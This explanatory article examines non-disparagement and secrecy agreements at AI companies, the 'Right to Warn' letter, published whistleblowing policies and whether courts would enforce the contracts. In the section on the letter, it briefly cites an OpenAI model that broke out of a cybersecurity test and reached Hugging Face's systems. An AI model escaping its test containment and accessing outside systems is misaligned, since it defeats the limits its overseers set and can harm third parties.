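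Legal risk is a better explanation for the June change that let former employees at competitors join the ordinary sales. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission had voted to ban most agreements that stop workers from joining a rival, including terms that penalise them for doing so. A federal court struck the rule down before it took effect, but OpenAI couldn't have known in June that this would happen. One lawyer told CNBC that the company's treatment of these former employees left a "plausible argument" for a lawsuit.

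OpenAI also gave up little in the May reversal. If it had never cancelled anyone's units, as it said, promising not to do so cost it no money. It could no longer use the threat of cancellation to silence people, but after 17 May, punishing a critic would probably have drawn more attention than the criticism.

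## What did the "right to warn" letter ask for, and how much of it has been granted?

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, twelve days after OpenAI sent its former staff a memo releasing them from their non-disparagement promises. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories were anonymous, including four current employees. The only named signatory still working at either company was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. He kept his job, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who want to raise concerns about AI companies.

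AIWI traces the group to Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers. His public account of that decision started the conversations that led to the letter.

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Bengio and Hinton had shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI. None of them worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind at the time, so they could support the letter's argument but couldn't confirm what the signatories had seen there.

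The signatories described no specific incident. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that people would read the letter according to what they already thought of the AI safety movement. That prediction was reasonable, since the letter gave sceptics no new evidence of danger. But the signatories' main claim was that insiders were not free to provide such evidence, and the OpenAI contracts leaked the month before supported that claim.

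### The argument for a right to warn

The signatories believed that AI could bring great benefits, and also that its risks ran from deeper inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. From there they argued roughly as follows:

1. AI companies know a lot about the dangers of their systems that the public does not, and have few duties to share it.
2. They have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and their own governance structures are not enough to change this.
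3. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.
4. Broad confidentiality agreements stop these people from raising concerns with anyone except the company, which may be the one ignoring the problem.
5. Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't help much, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

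The fourth step was slightly overstated in OpenAI's case, because its exit papers let people give information to government agencies. But that exception was less useful than it looks, because an agency can do little about a danger that breaks no law.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, illustrate the fifth step with the OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached Hugging Face's systems. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected her. Private-sector protections generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and a badly contained test may not be one of them.

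The second step has held up fairly well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for AI safety and Russell sits on the panel that grades the companies. Still, if companies can rewrite their own safety promises, outsiders have more reason to want to hear from the staff.

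### What staff could say, and to whom

William Saunders, one of the former OpenAI employees who signed the letter, explained its four principles in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He distinguishes trade secrets from other confidential information, and what a person may reveal depends on this distinction. By trade secrets and intellectual property he means information about how a system works that another organisation could use to copy it, harming the company's competitive position. Confidential information is anything about the company that is not public. It includes trade secrets, but also internal discussions and facts about safety systems that would give a competitor no advantage.

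If managers openly tell staff that they don't care whether the company's AI makes fair decisions, a typical NDA would forbid employees to repeat that confidential statement, even though a rival couldn't use it to build anything.

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" would cover barring a critic from share sales as well as cancelling her units. The principle concerns only opinions and public information, so it puts no secrets at risk. It is also limited to risk, so a company could still forbid a former employee from complaining about her old salary. Saunders's own version of the principle omits that limit.

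The second principle is a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Staff could use it to share confidential information, but only with people equipped to keep it confidential. In Saunders's example of a good system, a report goes simultaneously to every board member, an official at a relevant regulator and a technical expert at a government body with no regulatory power. His example of a bad system is a phone line to a single board member who can identify the caller and may prefer to keep embarrassing concerns quiet.

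Under his proposal, the report would go to several recipients at once so that no single one could bury it. The independent organisation would have to keep the company's secrets, but it could warn the public, without giving details, that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

The third principle is a culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff may raise risk-related concerns with the public as long as trade secrets stay protected. Saunders takes this to cover confidential information that isn't a trade secret, such as the managers' remark about fairness. The principle would also rule out quieter kinds of pressure. He imagines a company that invites staff to post monthly about how its safety work is going, "warts and all", then reprimands anyone who posts something negative. The principle would not protect an employee who used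 those posts to complain about her manager.

### Going public when other channels have failed

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept. It would bar retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about a risk "after other processes have failed". Saunders applies it to all confidential information related to the concern, including trade secrets. The signatories accepted that once a company has an adequate anonymous process, as described in the second principle, staff should use it first. Until then, staff could go public.

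This does not fit well with Saunders's reading of the third principle, which would let staff discuss much confidential information publicly from the start. He acknowledged that the principles were not fully precise. The simplest way to reconcile the two is to apply the duty to use internal channels first mainly to trade secrets.

The signatories did not say who decides that a process is inadequate or has failed. A company could always call its own process adequate, while an employee might go public simply because she dislikes the answer she got. Saunders suggests a deadline. In his example, an employee reports a concern, hears nothing for the 30 days that company policy allows, and then talks to a reporter, revealing as little as she can.

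A deadline works well against a company that would otherwise not respond, but it doesn't help if the company replies on day 29 that it has considered the matter and disagrees. An independent organisation could settle such a case because it could read the report and the reply without an interest in either side. So the fourth principle depends heavily on the second.

European law already contains something similar. In the EU appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company tells staff that the law may protect them for going to the media in a few situations:

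- They reported internally or to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit.
- They reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
- They reasonably believe that going to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that someone may hide or destroy the evidence.

A judge can apply tests like these afterwards, so neither the company nor the employee makes the final decision. However, the appendix covers potential breaches of EU law, and the signatories were mostly worried about dangerous conduct that is legal.

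The other objection is that the principle would encourage leaks. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* acknowledges that executives "rightly fear" letting staff freely release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. A rival would gain as much from learning a training method from a newspaper as from stealing it.

Saunders replies that the principle protects only disclosures needed to raise a concern. As one example of bad behaviour, he describes an employee who ignores a working anonymous channel and posts a rant containing intellectual property. He also says that nobody should need this option if a company's other processes are fair and responsive, which gives the company a reason to build such processes.

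Most insiders do seem to raise concerns internally first. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) figure that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally. The journalist who wrote the Transformer article has worked with many whistleblowers and found that nearly all tried an official channel before they came to the press. This suggests public leaks would be uncommon, but a single one could still do a lot of damage.

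Some information is also dangerous no matter who holds it. An employee who learns that a model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen can tell the public that the model failed its safety test without publishing the instructions. The signatories' rule against releasing confidential information "unnecessarily" would require her to leave them out, but a frightened or angry employee could misjudge what is necessary, and the signatories made no separate exception for hazardous material. An absolute ban on releasing model weights and weapons instructions would have answered the most serious version of the objection while giving up little.

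OpenAI did not take up the fourth principle when the letter appeared. It said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It also pointed to the anonymous hotline it had opened that April and a safety committee led by board members.

By January 2026, OpenAI had distinguished more clearly between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. OpenAI (2026) prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure, citing the importance of its technology to US national security. But its policy also lists any "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" of confidential information as misconduct. An employee could therefore lose her job for telling a reporter about the managers' remark on fairness, even though the remark is not a trade secret.

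The trade-secret objection is a good reason to hesitate over the fourth principle and perhaps parts of the third, but it gives companies no reason to refuse the first two.

### What the companies have put in writing

OpenAI was the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. The January 2026 version, which grew from three pages to 13, allows staff to report any good-faith concern that an OpenAI product could harm customers, third parties or society, even if no one has broken a law. They can also go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first. As written, the policy addresses much of what the signatories said about legal dangers.

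OpenAI's anonymous channel is weaker than the one the letter asked for. Reports go to OpenAI's Compliance team, which decides with relevant experts whether to pass them on to senior leadership or the board's safety committee. The team may also conclude that a concern is about a business decision that the right people are already making. OpenAI says it cannot use metadata to identify anonymous reporters, but does not describe a way for reporters to check this. It does not include an independent organisation among the recipients, and it mentions former employees only in the EU appendix.

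OpenAI also promises to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30. Its separate procedure for AI safety concerns has no such deadlines. Eve's 30-day test would therefore work at OpenAI if she reported fraud, but not if she reported a dangerous model.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the older version and judged that the new one met eight of them at least in part, though OpenAI said it had already begun the revision. The remaining gaps include the lack of any way for staff to appeal and a promise not to retaliate that may not be legally enforceable.

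Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, without the scandal that preceded OpenAI's. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. Anonymous reports go to the executive in charge of those rules, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describe an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety suggestions, but the anonymous channel is only for breaches, so it doesn't cover an employee's concern that the scaling policy itself is too weak. An employee could easily have that concern, since the Future of Life Institute has criticised Anthropic for weakening the policy's promise to pause. Anthropic has other internal reporting policies that may cover such concerns, but it had not published them by December 2025.

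Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI had not published full policies when AIWI checked in January 2026, though they may still have decent ones. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored each item out of 10 and gave Google an average of 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0, so even the leaders did poorly. These scores predate the policies that Anthropic and OpenAI published that winter. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, also requires large developers to give some of their staff an anonymous internal channel, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, so a company without a public policy may well have one.

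The table compares the most recent public commitments with the four principles. "Unclear" means the company has not published a policy that answers the question. The first principle depends mainly on contracts, so Anthropic and xAI have no score for it.

| Company | No gag over risks | Anonymous channel to board, regulators and outside body | Open criticism | Going public as a last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
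| OpenAI | Mostly | Partly | Inside the company only | No, outside limited EU cases |
| Anthropic | No score | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind | Disputed by staff | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Doubtful | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | No score | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI is rated "mostly" for its May 2024 promises, which left mutual non-disparagement agreements in place. Meta is rated "doubtful" because the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In the institute's view, this undermined an otherwise reasonable whistleblowing policy.

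Neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, said that one AI company, which he declined to name, had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get the policies published.

### Whether the channels work

A company can publish an excellent policy and still ignore the reports it receives. To check whether it does, outsiders would need to know how many reports staff make, what the company does about them and how many of the people who made them have since left. None of the major AI companies publishes these figures, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. Anthropic has come closest, by promising internal and external reviews of its compliance with its policy and by informally giving some information about how staff use its channel during a review with METR.

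Even good figures would be hard to interpret, because a company that received two reports in a year might have few problems, or its staff might not trust the channel.

A large share of the insiders AIWI interviewed did not know about or understand their company's system for raising concerns. In its anonymous survey, one person wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly", and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using the official channels. AIWI published quotations rather than numbers, and people who distrust their employer are probably more likely to answer a whistleblowing group's survey.

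Evidence from elsewhere gives their caution some support. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. Much of that is because most people report internally first, as about 75% of the successful whistleblowers of 2021 did. But if that share is typical, 95% is higher than one would expect if internal reports were no riskier than external ones. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ.

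In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded AI companies on governance and accountability, a category that includes whistleblowing and company structure. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F, based on evidence collected until early June. That autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers alleged that the company was punishing them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers.

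*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 warned publicly that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. The colleague's agreement is better evidence of a culture of open criticism than the warning, because the researcher had already resigned.

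## Do other AI companies bind their staff in the same way?

When Neel Nanda signed the right-to-warn letter in June 2024, he was bound by an agreement not to criticise Anthropic, where he had worked two years earlier. He had also agreed to keep the agreement secret, even its existence. His agreement became public a few weeks later, after Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign agreements similar to OpenAI's.

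Habryka said Anthropic had offered at least one person a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about the company, or anything that might harm its business, and to keep that promise secret. He was relying on private information that he said he couldn't share. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied publicly that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity. But he said it had put standard non-disparagement terms into its severance agreements by default, and into some employment contracts outside the US. He wrote that the company had come to think these terms conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June. Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed that the reply was the company's official position.

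That was nine days after OpenAI's memo to its former staff, so the scandal at OpenAI probably prompted the change. Anthropic did not announce it until Habryka raised the matter.

McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns. He did not say how many people had signed. The number may have been small, since companies usually offer severance only to people they dismiss or lay off. One employee checked their contract and found no such term. But Nanda did not think he was the person Habryka had in mind, which suggests that at least two people had signed.

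Habryka disputed McCandlish's statement that Anthropic regretted that some agreements were "unclear" about whether people could reveal that they had signed. He said the ones he had seen clearly forbade it. Nanda confirmed this for his own agreement and later published the wording, in which both sides agreed to keep its "terms and existence" confidential. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic did not deny having offered confidential agreements and was only saying that everyone could now talk about them.

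Other agreements may really have been ambiguous, and Nanda thought McCandlish might not have known about Nanda's agreement. But McCandlish's first answer would have given most readers the wrong idea if two people with direct knowledge had not contradicted him.

Nanda gave the most detailed account of leaving Anthropic. He worked there for six months, left in mid-2022 and received a cash payment for signing, but had no equity to lose. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated some changes, although Nanda did not contest the non-disparagement clause or the secrecy requirement. The non-disparagement clause was mutual, so Anthropic also promised not to disparage him. It had no stated end date, but it let him make protected disclosures (reports of wrongdoing that UK law shields from punishment) and report crimes or regulatory breaches to the authorities.

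These terms were much milder than OpenAI's. Even so, Nanda wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered turning down the money.

After Habryka's post, he asked Anthropic to release him, and it released him from both promises. He then wrote that he was broadly a fan of the company. His main criticism was that it seemed too willing to advance AI capabilities and worsen the race between companies, and that it had not explained a clear shift in its policies since the first version of Claude, its AI model.

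Many outsiders were making the same criticism, so the public had probably missed little in Nanda's case. But nobody could have known that while the agreement was secret. If he had praised Anthropic in 2023, people would have assumed that a former insider was speaking freely. Now that they know such agreements existed, they have some reason to discount even honest praise from anyone who left in those years.

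McCandlish's assurance covered safety, but McCandlish did not say whether Anthropic would enforce an old agreement against someone who criticised, say, its lobbying or its treatment of staff. The assurance was more generous than OpenAI's in one way, because Anthropic said it would keep honouring its own obligations under mutual agreements, even towards people who were now free to criticise its safety work. OpenAI left both sides of its mutual agreements in force.

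### Google DeepMind's employment contracts

In the same discussion, Habryka said it would have been "very weird" for Anthropic to ask people for such a promise when they started work, and that not even OpenAI had done so. Google DeepMind did ask new staff for one, at least in London.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, made the clause public when she resigned in October 2026, and the Washington Post reported on the dispute that followed on 3 November. The newspaper had reviewed one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, according to IBTimes' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). The contract barred the employee from criticising Google, even after leaving. Wilkins reports that many staff had to sign the clause to get the job. It is not known how many signed, but about 1,200 people work at DeepMind's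 London office.

A recruit who dislikes a non-disparagement clause in her job offer can turn the job down without losing anything she has earned, so her choice is freer than the one OpenAI's departing employees faced. But she also knows much less than they did. She has not yet seen an unreleased model or sat through an argument about a safety test, so she can't tell what she is agreeing not to talk about. When she later finds something to criticise, she can no longer refuse the clause she signed years earlier.

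She may not remember the clause. Liguori's colleagues checked their own contracts only after she had resigned and broken hers.

Liguori joined DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity through power grids more efficiently. She objected to Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud computing to the Israeli government, and to an April 2026 deal that let the US military use Google's AI for classified work. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her objections to what her employer was already doing with the concerns of researchers who had left AI companies over fears that AI might one day turn against humanity.

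Newspapers had already reported much of what she objected to, so the obstacle was the non-disparagement clause rather than her duty to keep secrets.

She had criticised Google while she still worked there. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes her telling Bloomberg that managers had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust the leadership. Fortune (2026) reported in May that another employee, DeepMind research scientist Alex Turner, had written publicly that he spent two months trying to prevent the military deal. It is not known whether Turner's contract contained the clause, so his post doesn't show that people bound by it felt free to speak.

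Liguori did know that she was bound, but she resigned on 20 October 2026, gave interviews and made the contract public. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". She told Ette Media (*'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'*, 2026) that people's perceived boundaries differ from "the real boundaries".

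The day after she resigned, the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch posted that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and its use in war because of their contracts. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) says that dozens of employees then joined an internal discussion of the clause. Staff pressed the company to remove it. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* describes them as petitioning their bosses, though no text or number of signatures has come out. (More than 600 employees had signed a separate petition in April, against the military deal.)

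Google partly backed down about two weeks after Liguori resigned, when an executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. A spokesperson said that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". The company had also recently changed its contracts for new hires so that the ban on criticism ends when they leave, but it left existing contracts unchanged.

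### Why staff want the old contracts changed too

If Google does not intend to enforce the clause, it may seem odd that employees care whether the words stay in a drawer. They told the Post that an executive's assurance still leaves them unsure what they can safely say. There are good reasons for that:

- The clause lasts for life, and the executives who gave the assurance will not. A researcher who is 30 today could outlast several changes of management, any of which might see the matter differently.
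- The assurance covers people who have left. Someone who criticises Google while she works there is still breaking her contract, and she could lose her job for it.
- The assurance gives her nothing to show a future employer, a publisher or a cautious spouse. An amended contract would.

One of the anonymous employees told the Post that if the clause isn't enforceable, then "the reason is to basically intimidate people."

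That may be unfair to Google, since large companies keep old boilerplate for years without anyone deciding to, and rewriting hundreds of contracts takes time. But Google could release people from one promise without rewriting their contracts, as OpenAI did with a memo six days after the first press report. A company with no plans to use a clause gives up very little by waiving it in writing, so the employee's suspicion becomes more reasonable the longer Google waits.

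On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google was looking to amend the existing contracts retroactively, though she does not say how she knows. DeepMind's London staff were also about to vote on forming a union. A union could press for the change, but its legal right to bargain over it is uncertain because DeepMind argues that staff may negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay.

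Liguori told Steinhorn that she had looked into other frontier AI companies and found none with such a restrictive clause. She may be right about current contracts, but McCandlish acknowledged in 2024 that Anthropic had once put non-disparagement terms in some employment contracts outside the US, and those terms could have been just as broad. Companies rarely publish their employment contracts, so her claim is hard to check.

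### Meta and the memoir

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have said that they will not use some or all of these promises. None of them is known to have taken a critic to arbitration or court for disparagement, as Meta has.

Facebook, now Meta, dismissed Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy, in 2017. She signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*, in which she accused the company's leaders of courting the Chinese government and accused a senior executive of sexual harassment. Meta said the book was false and defamatory.

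Meta took Wynn-Williams's severance agreement to an arbitrator instead of suing her for defamation, which would have required it to address whether her claims were true. The day after her book came out in the US, the arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it, to stop distributing it as far as that was in her control, and to make no more disparaging remarks. He thought Meta was likely to win its contract claim, and he made no finding about whether the book was accurate because the contract did not require one.

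Meta had silenced the author, but the publisher had signed no agreement with the company and kept selling the book, which reached the top of the New York Times bestseller list. The dispute probably helped sales. A former employee without a finished manuscript at a publisher would have been easier to silence.

Wynn-Williams testified to a US Senate subcommittee that April. Most of her evidence concerned Facebook's dealings with China, but she also said that the company had briefed Chinese officials on AI starting in 2015. Meta rejected her testimony as false. In September 2025 the British MP Louise Haigh told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta replied that she had not had to pay anything so far.

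Her book is mostly about social media, and her contract shows little about what Meta asks of the people who build its AI models. But it shows that a company can leave a clause unused for more than seven years and then invoke it within a day. DeepMind staff who distrust an informal assurance can point to this example. Meta does not seem to have relented since. The Future of Life Institute reported that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement in mid-2026, probably this one.

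### Is it fair to buy silence with severance?

Nanda and Wynn-Williams both signed agreements of a common kind when they left. People usually defend such agreements as a free exchange between adults, in which the company pays for a clean break and the employee can refuse the money and be no worse off.

This is a fairly convincing reply to the charge that companies coerce their staff, at least where the terms are like Nanda's. Anthropic paid for his lawyer and made a promise in return for his, and he risked nothing he had already earned. The reply doesn't defend OpenAI, which offered people only equity they had already earned.

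The public loses information through a non-disparagement agreement but has no say in it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would pay up to $100,000 to avoid an employee's criticism, and she values her freedom to make it at $30,000. If they settle on $60,000, the company gains $40,000 and she gains $30,000. But if her criticism would have led a regulator to look at a badly run safety test, and this was worth $500,000 to everyone else, the deal leaves society as a whole $430,000 poorer. The deal would go ahead even if the public's loss were $500 million, because neither side bears it.

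The public could in principle offer her more money to speak, but people don't know what she knows, and if the agreement is secret, they don't even know that she has information to sell.

Defenders of severance deals can still argue that most people who leave a company never criticise it in public, with or without a contract, so the public loses nothing when the company pays them to stay silent. They can add that some criticism is mistaken or spiteful and may do the public more harm than good. And if companies could not buy silence, they might offer less severance, which would hurt people who have just lost their jobs and have nothing alarming to report.

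There is also little sign that Anthropic was targeting people who knew something damaging. It included the terms by default, and lawyers' templates for start-ups commonly contain non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. Habit explains Anthropic's use of the terms at least as well as a wish to hide something does.

Those answers support some kind of deal, but not a lifelong ban on all criticism. A company worried about a bitter ex-employee could pay her to stay quiet for a few years about how she lost her job, while leaving her free to talk about risks to the public. That would still give the company most of the protection it wants.

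Hiding a promise not to criticise the company is harder to defend than hiding the amount the company paid. A company has an ordinary reason to hide the amount, since the next person to leave might demand the same. Hiding the promise mainly stops people from taking it into account when a former employee speaks about the company or stays silent.

### xAI, Microsoft and the others

Elon Musk's xAI does not appear to have disclosed what it asks its staff to sign, but the terms at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, may hint at it. The two companies merged in February 2026. TechCrunch reported in March 2024 that SpaceX could bar current and former employees from tender offers if they broke company policies or committed "an act of dishonesty against the company". The report said SpaceX could also buy back vested shares for nothing from anyone it had fired for cause. These powers resemble those in OpenAI's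 Aestas agreement. TechCrunch did not report that SpaceX had used them to obtain promises of silence, and it is unclear whether they apply to people who work on AI.

Microsoft announced in 2022 that its US settlement and separation agreements would no longer stop workers from disclosing what they believed was illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation or wage violations. This change would not protect an employee who wanted to speak about a dangerous but legal AI product. Microsoft's non-disparagement terms for AI staff, if it has any, are not public.

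There is also no public account of the terms at Amazon, Mistral in France, or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. This is weak evidence that they don't bind their staff in the same way, because such terms can stay hidden for years. OpenAI threatened departing employees' equity for about five years before outsiders found out, and Nanda's agreement stayed secret for two.

In the table, "enforced" means that the company is known to have taken someone to arbitration or court for disparagement.

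| Company | When people sign | What they get for it | Is the promise secret? | How long it lasts | Enforced? | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On leaving | Vested equity they had already earned | Yes, the terms were | For life | No known case | One-sided promises withdrawn in May 2024; mutual ones kept |
| Anthropic | On leaving; at hiring in some countries | Severance pay; the job | Yes, in at least some agreements | No end date in the one published clause | No known case | Removing the terms since June 2024; will not enforce old ones against safety concerns |
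| Google DeepMind (London) | At hiring | The job | Not known | For life | No known case | Dropped for leavers in new contracts; old contracts unchanged in November 2026, reportedly under review |
| Meta | On leaving, in the one known case | A severance package | Not known | Used more than seven years later | Yes, in 2025 | Apparently still enforcing in mid-2026 |
| xAI | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | No known case | Not known |
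| Microsoft | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | No known case | Since 2022, US exit agreements allow disclosure of some illegal conduct at work |

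## Would a court enforce these contracts?

No court is known to have ruled on OpenAI's exit terms. OpenAI released former employees from most of their non-disparagement promises before anyone is known to have challenged one, and a dispute would have gone to a private arbitrator, whose decision might never have become public. One former employee who had signed the release later took legal advice and commented under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that the whole agreement was "unlikely to be enforceable". This is a second-hand report of one legal opinion, but there are good arguments for that opinion.

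A former employee challenging the agreement would have had to rely on ordinary contract law, or on one of several statutes that each protect a particular kind of speech. The First Amendment would not have helped, because it restrains the US government, and OpenAI is a private company enforcing a contract.

### What did OpenAI give in return for silence?

OpenAI offered only to let a departing employee keep her vested units if she signed the agreement. If she already owned those units, OpenAI gave her nothing new in exchange for her promise, so the promise lacked consideration and did not bind her.

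OpenAI's best reply is that the units were never fully hers, because they always came with the condition that she sign a release when she left. By letting her keep them, OpenAI gave her something she would otherwise have lost. Plenty of pay is conditional in this way, such as a bonus paid only to people still employed in December.

Some courts are willing to enforce such conditions. Aestas was a Delaware company, and in January 2024 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* that a financial firm could withhold money from partners who had left for competitors, because they had accepted that term in their partnership agreement. A judge might likewise hold well-paid AI researchers to the terms they agreed to.

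This reply works quite well for the legal claims that departing employees gave up, but less well for their silence, because the condition in the Aestas agreement was narrower than the release. Section 7.5(c) required "a general release of claims" over matters up to the day the employee left, not a promise about what she would say afterwards. If she had signed a plain release of claims, she would arguably have met the condition and kept her units. OpenAI would then have had to offer something new for her silence. Courts rarely ask whether an exchange was fair, so a promise by OpenAI not to disparage her might have been enough.

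OpenAI could point out that the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", but a court would probably read those words narrowly, as a power to insist on a properly drafted release. If they let OpenAI add any promise it liked, it could also have demanded that a departing employee never work in AI again or hand over her savings. Both California and Delaware law require a party to use this kind of discretion in good faith, although that duty can't override a clear term.

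The release also seems to have broken one of the limits in the Aestas agreement. OpenAI had agreed there not to require a departing employee to give up rights over anything that happened after she left. But the release covered conduct up to "the date of this Agreement", which could be several days later. Someone who signed a week after her last day would have given up claims over that week, including any claim about how OpenAI had pressed her to sign. This undermines the idea that the condition covered any document OpenAI chose to give her to sign, though it doesn't make her promise of silence void.

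### Did employees have fair notice?

Courts generally hold people to documents they have signed, even if they didn't read them. But the equity papers mentioned only a general release, which even a careful recruit might have taken to mean an ordinary waiver of claims, as the forum post *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* points out.

The exit papers stated the clause plainly, so she could hardly claim that she signed it unknowingly, but she could argue that she signed under duress. Courts can set aside a contract if one side made a wrongful threat that left the other with no reasonable alternative. Whether OpenAI's threat was wrongful depends largely on whether it had a right to cancel her units, so the duress argument is no stronger than the one about consideration. Her written statement that she acted "without any duress" doesn't settle the matter, because anyone forced to sign the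 release would have been forced to sign that statement too.

She would also have had to be careful about how much she asked a court to strike down. Under paragraph 2 of the release, she kept her units only while the agreement remained in effect. If a court had declared the whole agreement void, OpenAI could have argued that she had never given it a release and had therefore lost her equity. Challenging only the non-disparagement clause would have been safer, because paragraph 18 kept the rest of the agreement in force if a court rejected one part. She would then have kept her units and been free to speak, and OpenAI would still have been protected from lawsuits.

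Overall, a former employee who had promised silence probably had a stronger argument than OpenAI about whether that promise was enforceable. Someone who refused to sign anything was in a weaker position because he had not met even the narrow version of the condition. He might have improved his position by sending OpenAI a signed, plain release of claims within the 60 days.

None of this helps people at other companies much, because Anthropic paid Neel Nanda money it did not already owe him, and Google DeepMind gave its London staff jobs.

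### California's law on unlawful acts at work

Section 12964.5 of California's Government Code closely fits OpenAI's release. *Senate Bill No. 331* (2021) extended the section to exit agreements, so an employer may not use one to stop a departing employee from disclosing information about unlawful acts in the workplace. These include harassment, discrimination, and "any other conduct that the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful". The rule protects her even if she is wrong about the law, as long as her belief is reasonable. She can speak to anyone, including a newspaper.

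The rule still lets an employer ask for a general release, keep the amount of a severance payment secret, and protect trade secrets and other confidential information that doesn't involve unlawful acts in the workplace. The phrase "in the workplace" would plainly cover a manager harassing his staff, but it is less clear whether it would cover a company releasing a dangerous model to the public in breach of a regulation.

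If a non-disparagement clause restricts talk about working conditions, the law also requires the employer to include a sentence saying that the employee may discuss conduct she has reason to believe is unlawful. OpenAI left this sentence out of its 2024 release. The release's exception for rights that "cannot be waived by agreement" was a poor substitute, because an employee would need a lawyer to work out what it covered.

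The omission could make the whole clause unenforceable. Any provision that violates these rules "shall be unenforceable", and the rules require employers to add the sentence. Read literally, this means that a former employee whose clause lacks the sentence could criticise even OpenAI's lawful conduct. A court might instead refuse to enforce the clause only against people who discuss unlawful acts, reasoning that the legislature wanted to protect only them. The literal reading is at least plausible, and it may be the best statutory argument that OpenAI's non-disparagement clause never bound anyone who signed it in California after 2021.

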